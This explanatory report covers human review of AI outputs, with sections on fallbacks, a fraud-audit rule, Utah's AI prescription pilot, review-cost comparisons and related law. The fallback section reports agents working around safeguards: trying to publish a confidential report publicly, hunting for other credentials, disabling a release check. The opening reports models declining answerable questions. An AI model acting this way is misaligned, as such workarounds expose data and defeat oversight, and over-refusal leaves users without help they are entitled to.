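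Instructing a model to decline can work, but the model may also decline questions it could answer. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering questions they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. These are old models, but newer ones can be cautious too. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

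A model can decline more often without giving fewer right answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.8% of the questions in *KGHaluBench* correctly. Llama declined far more often, so it was wrong on 30% of the questions, compared with 59% for Gemma.

The most knowledgeable model may still often give wrong answers instead of declining. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy at 79%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67. This implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered about 9%. So when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The net score doesn't penalise refusals, but they might still be a problem for a customer who needs an answer.

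### A thousand fallbacks at once

A fallback can be safe in a single case but cause harm when many cases trigger it at once. One driverless taxi waiting at a dark junction is a nuisance, but hundreds can block a city's streets. Testing cases one at a time doesn't reveal this problem.

Suppose an airline's assistant handles 10,000 questions a day and asks customers to phone when it can't answer. If it does this for 1% of questions and each call takes six minutes, staff spend 10 hours a day on the calls. If a storm raises the share to 30%, the calls take 300 hours. The assistant is still right to decline each question, but the customers can't get through.

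The company can prepare by setting a limit on each fallback and choosing another for cases beyond it. Once the phone line is full, for example, the assistant could record each claim and confirm that the customer won't lose any rights by waiting. This fallback is closer to holding the current state, and it doesn't need more staff on the day. The company should also test what happens when every case triggers the fallback in the same hour.

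### When the fallback is the dangerous act

A substitute action can do more harm than the failure that prompted it. Anthropic describes an agent at the company that tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt to publish and asked the user what to do. The failed upload would have delayed the work by a few minutes, while publication could have permanently exposed confidential information.

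Anthropic's other incidents follow the same pattern. One agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials. Another failed a check before releasing software and tried again with the check turned off. In both cases, the agent treated the obstacle as a fault to work around, though it may have been a safeguard working as intended.

None of these actions was a fallback in the strict sense, because nobody had chosen them in advance. An alternative that an agent improvises is a new action, so it needs at least as thorough a check as the original. A company can also require that an alternative never reach more people, use more permissions or be harder to undo than the action it replaces. Saving the report on the user's own computer would have met that requirement.

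A planned fallback can be dangerous outside the conditions its designers assumed. Emergency braking protects a car from an obstacle ahead but can cause a crash if another car is close behind. Pandya and colleagues' monitor overestimated what its recovery controller could do, which shows why engineers have to test the fallback as well as its trigger. They have to test it in the situations that will trigger it, where sensors, networks or staff have often already failed.

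## Moving from full review to sampling, and back

A company that reviews every output of a new AI system usually hopes to review fewer once the system has done well. Good results can justify that, but they come from past outputs, and the company has to decide how to review future ones. As the results get older, they become weaker evidence of how the system performs now.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a formal rule for this decision. Utah is trying a similar approach, with looser rules, for an AI system that renews prescriptions.

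### A rule for fraud decisions

Banks use software that scores each transaction by how likely it is to be fraudulent. Under Deng's rule, the software approves transactions with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to an analyst. The bank sets one limit on the share of approved transactions that are fraudulent, such as 2%, and another on the share of blocked transactions that are legitimate, such as 5%.

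A low score isn't enough for automatic approval. Before each period, such as a day, the system checks whether recent evidence allows it to act alone:

1. It starts with a fixed list of possible cut-offs, such as "approve everything that scores below 0.04".
2. For each cut-off, it collects the results of random audits of past transactions in that score range. Some results arrive days later, because a fraud may come to light only when a customer disputes the charge.
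3. It calculates an upper limit on the error rate in those audits. This allows for a lucky sample and for the number of cut-offs and periods it tests.
4. It adds an allowance for change since the audits, which is the fastest plausible daily rise in the error rate multiplied by the average age of the audits in days.
5. If the total is within the company's limit, the cut-off passes. The system uses the widest range that passes for each action and sends everything else to people.

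In one example from a dataset of online payments, the system had 6,643 audits of transactions that scored below about 0.037. The audits were 15 days old on average and included 85 frauds, or 1.3%. The upper limit was 1.91% and Deng had set the allowance for change at zero, so the range passed. The system approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 transactions. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approvals. Of the 2,777 approvals, 41 (1.5%) turned out to be frauds.

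That range would have failed with even a small allowance for change. A possible rise of 0.01 percentage points a day adds 0.15 points over 15 days, bringing the total to 2.06%. The system would then have needed a narrower range.

### Why past audits can't certify today's risk

Deng proves that past audits and current scores can't by themselves guarantee today's error rate. A company could see exactly the same transactions, scores and audit results in two different situations. In the first, every transaction the system approves today is legitimate. In the second, every one is fraudulent, perhaps because criminals have learned to imitate ordinary purchases. The company can't tell which situation it is in, so it makes the same decision in both, and any guarantee that the error rate is below 100% is false in the second.

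More audits only make the estimate of the past error rate more precise, so the company also has to assume a limit on how fast the error rate can rise. It can base this limit on experience or policy, but has to choose it before looking at the audit errors.

Under this assumption, audit evidence effectively expires. Suppose the error limit is 2%, the audits give an upper bound of 1.5%, and the company allows for a rise of 0.02 percentage points a day. If the audits are 10 days old on average, the total is 1.7%, which is within the limit. Once their average age exceeds 25 days, the total is above 2% and people have to resume full review of those cases, even if nobody has found a new error.

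Older evidence also has to be stronger to pass. With a 2% error limit and 95% confidence, a company needs 149 fresh audits with no errors. If the audits are older and the allowance for change uses up half the limit, the company needs 299 with no errors. Deng's rule requires more audits than this because it tests many cut-offs over many periods.

### How much the rule automated

Deng tested the rule on three datasets of past transactions, taken in the order they happened. The datasets included the right answers, so Deng simulated the audits by revealing a random share of those answers after a delay. The table shows average results with no allowance for change.

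| Dataset | Limit on frauds among approvals | Audit rate | Automated | Reviewed by people, including audits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Online payments | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| European card payments | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The two columns on the right add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the automated transactions. Almost all the automated decisions were approvals, and only the bitcoin data provided enough evidence to block transactions automatically.

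Average fraud rates among approved transactions stayed below the limits, but only narrowly for bitcoin, at 1.93%. The bitcoin error rate exceeded the limit in about 20% of individual periods. Limiting the number of frauds also doesn't limit the money lost. In the card data, frauds' share of the approved value was about three times their share of approved transactions.

Luck also mattered. Depending on which card payments the simulation happened to audit, the system automated anywhere from about 33% to 96% of them.

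The rule works with any scoring model, but people have more to review when the model is worse. When Deng replaced the original model with a simpler one, automation fell from 84% to 36% for online payments and from 81% to 36% for bitcoin.

### Why more audits first reduce the workload

Auditing more transactions can reduce the total amount of human review. In a separate set of runs on the online payments, the total review load fell from 27.0% to 23.2% when the audit rate rose from 5% to 10%, then climbed to 29.5% at a 20% audit rate and 37.6% at 30%.

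If the system automates a share *A* of transactions and people audit a share *q* of those, the total load is:

**(1 − *A*) + *q* × *A***

The first part is the cases that analysts decide, and the second is the audits of automated cases. Deng reports the totals, and the formula gives the approximate split:

| Audit rate | Decided by analysts | Audits of automated transactions | Total reviewed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
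| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

At a 5% audit rate, the system has too little evidence to approve some ranges that are probably safe, so analysts must decide those cases. Doubling the rate to 10% increases audits by 4.7 percentage points but reduces analyst decisions by 8.5 points. Doubling it again to 20% increases audits by 9.1 points and reduces decisions by only 2.8 points, because the system already has enough evidence for most of the ranges it can safely automate.

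The best audit rate differs between datasets. With no delay in the results, the load was lowest for both card payments and bitcoin when 20% of transactions were audited. Delays make audits less useful because the company pays for each one immediately but has to wait for the evidence. At the 20% rate, a delay of seven periods cut automation for bitcoin from 75% to 42%.

### Choosing the allowance for change

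Automation is very sensitive to the assumed rate of change. For online payments with a 2% limit, the averages were:

| Assumed daily rise in the error rate | Share automated |
|---:|---:|
| None | 84.4% |
| 0.01 percentage points | 71.1% |
| 0.02 percentage points | 53.0% |
| 0.05 percentage points | 5.4% |
| 0.10 percentage points | 0% |

If the allowance is too small, the rule can permit unsafe automation. When Deng simulated true error rates slightly above the limit, the rule wrongly permitted automation up to 99.96% of the time with no allowance, up to 61% with half the correct allowance, and up to 4% with the correct allowance. An allowance 50% too large almost eliminated these mistakes, but the rule then permitted safe automation only 1.2% of the time, compared with 29.5% with the correct allowance.

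Companies may struggle to estimate the right allowance from their own records. When Deng tried this with the earlier part of each dataset, there were so few audits that the typical estimate was 8 to 16 times the entire error limit. Companies therefore still have to use judgement to set the allowance, but the rule makes them state their assumption and shows how much automation depends on it.

A company can't simply copy another's allowance. The system still automated 99.2% of the synthetic bank account applications in a fourth dataset with a monthly allowance equal to 10% of the error limit. Deng had predicted that this allowance would end all automation, as the same share per period had on the three datasets tested earlier. It used up little of the limit because the evidence was only one month old.

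No analysts took part in these tests, which assume that every audit gives the right answer.

### Utah's three phases

Utah lets companies test AI systems that its laws would otherwise prohibit or leave in doubt. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used an AI system to renew prescriptions for residents with long-term conditions.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks a national prescription network for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances, and it has to send complex or contradictory cases to a doctor.

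Reports disagree on how much of this work doctors check. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out these phases:

| Phase | Cases | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal goes to a pharmacy |
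| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, doctors also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

The agreement defines the first phase by number of patients, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes it as 250 requests in each group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case in that phase. The state can amend the plan in writing, so these reports may reflect later changes.

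The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, such as heart medicines and mental health medicines. Reviewing 250 requests in each class would take at least 2,250 reviews, but if the count is 250 patients in total, that is little more than one patient per drug.

The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. The state says the company must demonstrate consistent safety before moving on, so reaching 250 patients doesn't automatically end the phase. But the agreement doesn't set a pass mark for any of the measures it lists, such as how often doctors agree with the system. Deng's rule, by contrast, requires a company to choose its error limit before it looks at the results.

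### What doctors found in phase one

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. At least one doctor agreed with the system in 97% of all recommended renewals.

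For every 100 requests, these figures imply:

- The system recommended 72 renewals. The first doctor had doubts about six or seven of them, and neither doctor agreed with about two.
- The system escalated 28 requests, of which doctors considered about nine overcautious.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because a second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the system. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. To measure agreement fairly, the company would also have to send the second doctor a random sample of the cases the first had approved.

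In these reviews, Doctronic's own doctors judged each renewal using the information the system had gathered. They may also have been inclined to accept its recommendation, as radiologists were in the mammography experiment on automation bias. However, a disagreement doesn't prove that the system was wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. It also rates the risks in the disputed cases as generally mild.

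In October, the public radio station KUER published more company data, obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600. The rest may include requests that were escalated, that patients abandoned, or that ended in a failed identity check. Two doctors both disagreed with the system in 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. If those 13 were among the completed requests, they made up more than 2% of them.

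### The case for the pilot

Doctronic argues in *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) that slow renewals also harm patients, because people often miss doses when they can't get a renewal in time. In its proposal to the state, the company notes that all but five of Utah's counties have at least some areas with a shortage of primary care doctors. It also says that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so the fair comparison for an AI renewal may be a quick signature rather than a full appointment.

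The state argues instead that a controlled trial is the way to find out whether the system is safe. The Utah Department of Commerce says in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor approves every renewal in phase one, so patients already receive the normal standard of care. Doctronic must report monthly, and the state can change or cancel the pilot.

That is a good argument for continuing phase one, but it doesn't show that the state should start phase three. The same is true of the safety record. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctors could stop unsafe renewals during that time, so the record doesn't show how safe the system would be alone. The office also said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

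### Objections from doctors and researchers

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking officials to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that the state had not consulted it. Officials refused to suspend the pilot but have since set up a joint working group with the board.

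Jaiswal and colleagues raised a more specific problem in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August. Nonalgorithmic reports that they found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. They wrote that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have. Some drugs on the list require blood tests for safe use, including levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid.

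The system asks patients about recent tests, and it has escalated some cases because the patient needed new laboratory work. This helps when patients know they have missed a test, but not when they had the test and never heard that the result was abnormal. They would truthfully say the test was done, and the system would have no reason to escalate.

Doctors who see only what the system collected could miss the problem too. Some did ask for missing laboratory results before approving a renewal, but once the system works alone, nobody will ask for those results unless its rules require them.

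The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers this objection, weighing the advantages of requiring access to patients' existing health records against how much information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. The changes to the pilot listed in the state's presentation include better record requirements, the removal of one drug, and an independent check of the company's data. Ten volunteer clinicians are carrying out the state's review, according to Nonalgorithmic.

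### What 250 clean reviews can establish

Suppose doctors had reviewed 250 renewals and found no dangerous errors. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If doctors catch only 70% of such errors, the limit rises to about 1.7%. If they still had found none after all 1,250 reviews in phases one and two, the limit would fall to about 0.24%, or 0.34% with the 70% catch rate.

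Even these limits apply only to the mix of drugs and patients in the sample. If a third of the first 250 patients took blood pressure medicine, the reviews would provide very little evidence about a drug that only two took. Limiting the error rate to 1.2% for each of about 190 drugs would take 250 clean reviews per drug, or nearly 48,000 in total. The state could reduce that total by grouping drugs with similar risks and reviewing 250 requests per group. It could then automate the groups with enough evidence first.

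The reviews also can't reveal errors that depend on information the doctors don't have. If 2% of patients had an abnormal result that neither the system nor the reviewer knew about, all 250 reviews could still find no errors. To find such errors, the state could give independent doctors the full medical records for a random sample of renewals and see how often they decide differently.

Phase three would add evidence very slowly at the pilot's current size. The pilot completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or fewer than 67 a month, so a 10% sample would contain at most seven a month. An error affecting 1% of renewals would take more than a year, on average, to appear in that sample. Demand may grow once patients no longer have to wait for a doctor, but while numbers are low, a fixed minimum number of reviews would be safer than a percentage.

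### When to return to full review

Sampling detects a rise in errors only after they have happened. Suppose the fraud rate among approved online payments in Deng's example jumped to 10% overnight, and audit results took three days to arrive. The system would approve about 830 frauds before the first results showed the change. Companies should therefore restore full review as soon as they know of a change that could invalidate earlier evidence, without waiting for errors to appear in the sample.

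Sound triggers include:

- A new model version, or new instructions or thresholds. Past reviews measured a different system, and Deng's guarantee applies only while the scoring model stays fixed.
- Changed inputs, such as new drugs, a different group of patients or a missing data source. A sudden fall in escalations is also a warning, because the system may have become more confident without becoming more accurate.
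- A serious error, even if the average error rate is still within its limit. One patient harmed by a missed drug interaction may mean that the system misses the same interaction every time.
- An upper error limit that no longer passes once the company adds the allowance for change. This can happen because audits find more errors or because they have become too old.
- A failure of the audits themselves, for instance when reviewers fall behind or start missing planted errors.

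An unusual change in inputs can justify more review, but stable inputs don't show that the system is still safe, so they aren't a reason to reduce review. Deng points out that changes in unlabelled scores can't establish how the error rate has changed, so fraud could increase while the scores look the same.

Utah will probably face the first trigger soon. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which doctors considered it overcautious. The state says it is in no hurry for this. The agreement allows regular updates during the pilot but doesn't require the company to restart the count of reviewed patients after one. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned in a commentary that companies may make major changes after approval with less scrutiny than at the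 start, according to TechTarget.

A company can sometimes restore full review for only the decisions a problem affects. If the system misses an interaction with one blood thinner, doctors could review every renewal for patients who take it while the company checks related drugs. A new model version affects every decision, so the company should restore review more broadly. When deciding whether to reduce review again, it should count only the audits it has done since the change.

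Returning to full review also requires enough reviewers. In Deng's online payments example, full review would have roughly quadrupled the day's work, from 798 cases to 3,267. Staff who have spent months checking a small sample can't take on that much extra work at once. The company could arrange extra reviewers in advance, accept fewer cases or hold doubtful outputs until someone can check them. Holding a prescription is safe only if the patient has enough medicine left, so the system should accept requests early enough to leave time for a doctor's review.

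## The four strategies compared on one workload

The four strategies can be compared directly because each handles the same invented workload of 10,000 outputs a day. As before, 1,000 of the outputs are consequential, the system flags 1,000 as uncertain, and a review costs $4 and catches 70% of errors.

Two strategies need further assumptions. In draft mode, reading a draft also costs $4, but people catch only a third of errors, as the doctors did in the simulation with faulty drafts. The fallback might be to ask the customer for a receipt and then apply a fixed refund rule. It costs $30 each time and always prevents the error.

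| Strategy | Reviews per day | Consequential errors released | Total daily cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | 0 | 29 | $63,220 |
| Review a random 1,000 before release | 1,000 | 27 | $62,795 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 8.7 | $58,966 |
| Draft-only for the 1,000 consequential outputs | 1,000 | 19.3 | $47,887 |
| Review the 1,000 uncertain outputs | 1,000 | 15 | $36,700 |
| Review the 1,000 consequential outputs | 1,000 | 8.7 | $26,620 |
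| Fallback for the 100 uncertain consequential outputs | 0 | 9 | $26,220 |

Each total adds the cost of reviews or fallbacks to the losses from errors that still get through:

- Reviewing everything costs 10,000 × $4 = $40,000. Reviewers miss 30% of the errors, which leaves losses of 0.3 × $63,220 = $18,966, for a total of $58,966.
- Reviewing the 1,000 uncertain outputs costs $4,000. Releasing them all would cause losses of $43,600, and reviewers miss 30% of that, or $13,080. Errors that the system didn't flag cost another $19,620, for a total of $36,700.
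- Reviewing a random 1,000 also costs $4,000. The sample contains about a tenth of the errors, so reviewers prevent 7% of the $63,220 in losses, or about $4,425. The company saves only $425.
- The fallback costs 100 × $30 = $3,000. The other consequential outputs still cause losses of $18,000 and the routine ones $5,220, for a total of $26,220.

Reviewing all 10,000 outputs stops no more consequential errors than reviewing only the 1,000 consequential ones. The other 9,000 reviews cost $36,000 and prevent only $3,654 in routine losses.

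Draft mode does badly here only because of its low catch rate. If people caught 70% of the errors in drafts, draft mode would cost the same $26,620 as ordinary review. The comparison also leaves out any time drafts save staff who would otherwise write the text themselves.

### Choosing by consequence or by uncertainty

With the same 1,000 reviews, choosing outputs by consequence costs $10,080 a day less than choosing them by uncertainty. The value of a single review in each group explains the difference:

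| Outputs | Average loss one review prevents | Gain after the $4 cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Consequential, flagged | 0.2 × 0.7 × $2,000 = $280 | $276 |
| Consequential, not flagged | 0.01 × 0.7 × $2,000 = $14 | $10 |
| Routine, flagged | 0.2 × 0.7 × $20 = $2.80 | −$1.20 |
| Routine, not flagged | 0.01 × 0.7 × $20 = $0.14 | −$3.86 |

Both strategies review the 100 flagged consequential outputs but use the other 900 reviews differently. Choosing by uncertainty assigns them to flagged routine outputs and loses 900 × $1.20 = $1,080. Choosing by consequence assigns them to unflagged consequential outputs and gains 900 × $10 = $9,000.

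Uncertainty still matters within a class. Reviewing a flagged consequential output prevents 20 times as much loss as reviewing an unflagged one, so a company that can afford only 100 reviews should use them all on the flagged ones. That would cut the total from $63,220 to $35,620, less than the company would pay if it reviewed all 1,000 uncertain outputs.

### A combined policy

The company can do better by choosing the cheapest treatment for each group. A flagged consequential output costs $400 on average if the system releases it, $124 if a person reviews it and $30 if the system uses the fallback, so the fallback is cheapest. For an unflagged consequential output, the figures are $20, $10 and $30, so review is cheapest. Routine outputs are cheapest to release.

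| Outputs | Treatment | Daily cost |
|---|---|---:|
| 100 consequential, flagged | Fallback | $3,000 |
| 900 consequential, not flagged | Review before release | $3,600 for reviews + $5,400 in losses |
| 9,000 routine | Release | $5,220 in losses |
| 300 of the released routine outputs | Random check afterwards | $1,200 |
| **Total** | **1,200 reviews** | **$18,420** |

This is $8,200 less than reviewing all the consequential outputs, and consequential errors that reach customers fall to about three a day.

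The random checks add $1,200 to the total and save nothing in this calculation, which assumes that error rates never change. Their purpose is to detect such changes, for example after a faulty update. The company might still decide that 300 checks are too many, since they cost almost a quarter as much as the routine losses they are meant to monitor.

The company also needs to sample the fallback cases. About 80 of the 100 outputs that the system withholds each day would have been right. If the model improves and that number rises to 99, the company will keep using a fallback it no longer needs unless somebody checks the withheld outputs.

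### If reviewers catch fewer errors

The 70% catch rate is probably the weakest assumption, because measured rates vary widely. The table also shows the totals at 40% and at 13.6%, the rate at which testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped dangerous commands.

| Strategy | 70% caught | 40% caught | 13.6% caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Review everything | $58,966 | $77,932 | $94,622 |
| Review the 1,000 uncertain outputs | $36,700 | $49,780 | $61,290 |
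| Review the 1,000 consequential outputs | $26,620 | $44,020 | $59,332 |
| Fallback only | $26,220 | $26,220 | $26,220 |
| Combined policy | $18,420 | $23,820 | $28,572 |

Reviewing everything is worse than reviewing nothing if reviewers catch less than about 63% of the errors. At a catch rate of 13.6%, even the combined policy costs more than the fallback alone. Reviewing an unflagged consequential output is worthwhile only if reviewers catch more than 20% of the errors, so at 13.6% the company should release those outputs without review or find another safeguard for them.

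Catch rates may also differ between strategies, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The 1,000 uncertain outputs contain 200 errors, while the 1,000 consequential ones contain only 29. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the uncertain outputs, they have to catch at least 53% in the consequential ones for choosing by consequence to be the better strategy. If their catch rate fell by the same proportion as the radiologists' did, it would be about 56%, and the advantage of choosing by consequence would shrink from $10,080 to about $1,800.

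### If the company misjudges the stakes

Choosing which outputs to review by consequence also requires knowing which ones are consequential. Because flagged outputs are 20 times as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones, this strategy prevents more loss than reviewing flagged outputs only if a consequential error loses more than 20 times as much as a routine one, which here means more than $400.

Suppose a consequential error really costs $300. Reviewing the uncertain outputs would then cost $11,200 in total, and reviewing the consequential ones would cost $11,830. It would be best to review only the 100 outputs that are both uncertain and consequential, for a total of $10,120.

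If a consequential error costs more than about $8,700, the $30 fallback is cheaper than review even for outputs the system is confident about, because reviewers miss some errors. The company should then stop letting the assistant make those decisions.

The company may also put outputs in the wrong class. A reply about order status looks routine, but it might tell a customer that there is still time to cancel when the deadline has passed. If 90 of the 9,000 outputs classed as routine are really consequential, with the usual error rates, about 2.6 of them are wrong each day, which adds about $5,170 to the combined policy's cost. Reviewing uncertain outputs would catch some of these errors, because the system flags uncertain outputs in every class. That strategy would become the better use of 1,000 reviews if more than about 360 of the outputs classed as routine were really consequential.

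Random checks can reveal this problem sooner than complaints would. A daily sample of 300 routine outputs would contain about three misclassified ones, and a reviewer can notice that an output is in the wrong class even when its content is right. To catch these, the company has to ask reviewers to record how serious an error would have been, as well as whether they found one.

### If only 300 reviews a day are possible

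A smaller team has to choose even more carefully which outputs it reviews. The table compares three ways to use 300 reviews, leaving out the random checks.

| Use of 300 reviews | Total daily cost |
|---|---:|
| A random 300 of the 1,000 uncertain outputs | $55,264 |
| All 100 uncertain consequential outputs and 200 other consequential ones | $33,620 |
| Fallback for the 100 uncertain consequential outputs, and 300 reviews of other consequential ones | $23,220 |

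A random 300 of the uncertain outputs would include only about 30 consequential ones, so reviewers would spend 90% of their time on cases where a review costs more than it saves. Park and colleagues proposed ranking outputs by how much a review would save, which avoids this.

The limit also raises the cost of random checks. A check costs $4 when reviewers have spare time, but when they don't, it replaces a review that would have prevented $14 of losses on average. Moving 50 of the 300 reviews to random checks would raise the total cost by $700 a day. A company with few reviewers may still need some checks to detect changes, but it has good reason to keep the sample small.

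### If the fallback costs more than $124

The combined policy uses a fallback for uncertain consequential outputs because the fallback costs less than review. Reviewing one of these outputs costs $4 plus an expected loss of $120 (0.2 × 0.3 × $2,000) from errors the reviewer misses, or $124 in total, so the company should switch to review if the fallback costs more than that. At $200 per fallback, the combined policy would cost $35,420 a day, and replacing the fallback with review would reduce that to $27,820.

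The limit rises when reviewers are less reliable. If they catch a third of errors, review costs about $271 on average, so a $200 fallback would be better.

The cost of the fallback has to include whatever happens afterwards. If the assistant only postpones a decision until a reviewer is free, the company still pays $124 for the review, plus the cost of the customer's wait. A $30 fallback is realistic only if it settles most cases, for example by getting the missing receipt. Its cost could also exceed $124 on days when many customers trigger it at once.

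### Letting the system grant but not refuse

A company can also use one-sided automation, in which the system can grant a request by itself but has to send any refusal to a person. This makes sense when a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong grant.

Suppose the assistant handles 500 refund requests a day and would grant 400 and refuse 100. Each decision has a 2.9% chance of being wrong. A wrong grant costs the company a $150 refund, while a wrong refusal costs $2,000, including the customer's losses and the dispute that follows. Review would save about $3 per grant and $41 per refusal. At $4 per review, the company should release the grants without review and have a person check all 100 refusals.

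People rarely complain about a wrong grant, and they often don't challenge a wrong refusal either. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) quotes state senator Josh Becker, who cited Kaiser Family Foundation figures showing that American health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them. With so few appeals, an insurer can't rely on them to find its mistakes. The figures don't measure how often insurers were wrong, since many of the denials were probably correct.

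Which outcome is safer to automate depends on the decision. A wrongly approved prescription can hurt the patient. Utah's system can renew a prescription by itself in the pilot's later phases and sends doubtful requests to a doctor, but this protects patients from wrong refusals more than from unsafe renewals. For account closures, the company might let the assistant keep an account open but require a person to close it.

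With one-sided automation, dishonest customers may learn which requests the system always grants, so staff still need to check a random sample of grants. Reviewers may also show automation bias, because they receive only proposed refusals and so know what the system recommended in every case. To reduce this risk, the company could mix in some proposed grants and hide the recommendation until the reviewer has decided.

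### Decisions that the law reserves for people

Some laws limit these choices whatever the calculation shows. California's SB 1120 comes closest to requiring one-sided automation. It governs how health plans and disability insurers use AI to decide whether to cover care (Fenwick, *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review and Management*). It took effect on 1 January 2025.

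The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) states that a tool may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services based on medical necessity". That list doesn't include approval, but the guidance also says only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may determine medical necessity, so an insurer shouldn't assume it can automate every approval. Breaking the law can lead to civil and criminal penalties, according to Reed Smith (2024).

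Because of the ban on delay, holding a request for medical care when the system's confidence is low could itself be unlawful, although the same fallback would be a cautious choice for a refund. The insurer needs enough qualified staff to decide those medical cases promptly.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

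A company that relies on consent can let its system refuse a request and bring in a person only if the customer objects, whereas California's SB 1120 requires a professional's judgement before a denial. If customers object as rarely as American patients appeal, review on request will catch far fewer wrong refusals than review beforehand.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 to make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, which criticizes the plan. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Member states have resisted a broader rewrite. A May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, keeps Article 22 as a right, with the same three exceptions.

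The Council agreed its position on the wider package in October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, and the two sides can't begin final negotiations before then. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is broader but doesn't apply yet. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It was due to apply to many of these systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it:

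| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas, such as employment, education and essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are part of regulated products or are such products themselves | 2 August 2028 |

Many older systems will be exempt from the requirement for longer. If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the rules apply only once the company significantly changes the system's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

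One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the changes mostly bought time. DLA Piper warns that businesses still need to classify, document and govern their systems despite the extra time.

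None of these three laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could have a person review every decision the law covers and still miss most errors if the reviewers are rushed or poorly informed.

### Who bears the harm

A more basic objection is that putting a price on harm hides who suffers it. The total is the same whether the losses fall on the company or on a customer, and whether or not the same people keep bearing them.

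Suppose 100 of the 900 unflagged consequential outputs go to customers who write in Spanish, and those 100 outputs contain 6 of the 9 errors. The error rate for these customers is then 6%, compared with about 0.4% for everyone else, but the expected loss is still $18,000. The EU regulation that postponed Article 14 describes a similar danger, that biased tools for assessing permit and licence applications could effectively prevent certain groups from using public services.

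A company can also greatly understate a harm by counting only what it has to pay. If a wrong refusal does $2,000 of harm to a customer, but only one customer in 500 challenges it and receives compensation, the average cost to the company is $4. Reviewing even a flagged refusal would then save the company only 0.2 × 0.7 × $4 = $0.56, so it would release the refusal unchecked. The calculation has to include the customer's harm, whether or not the customer complains.

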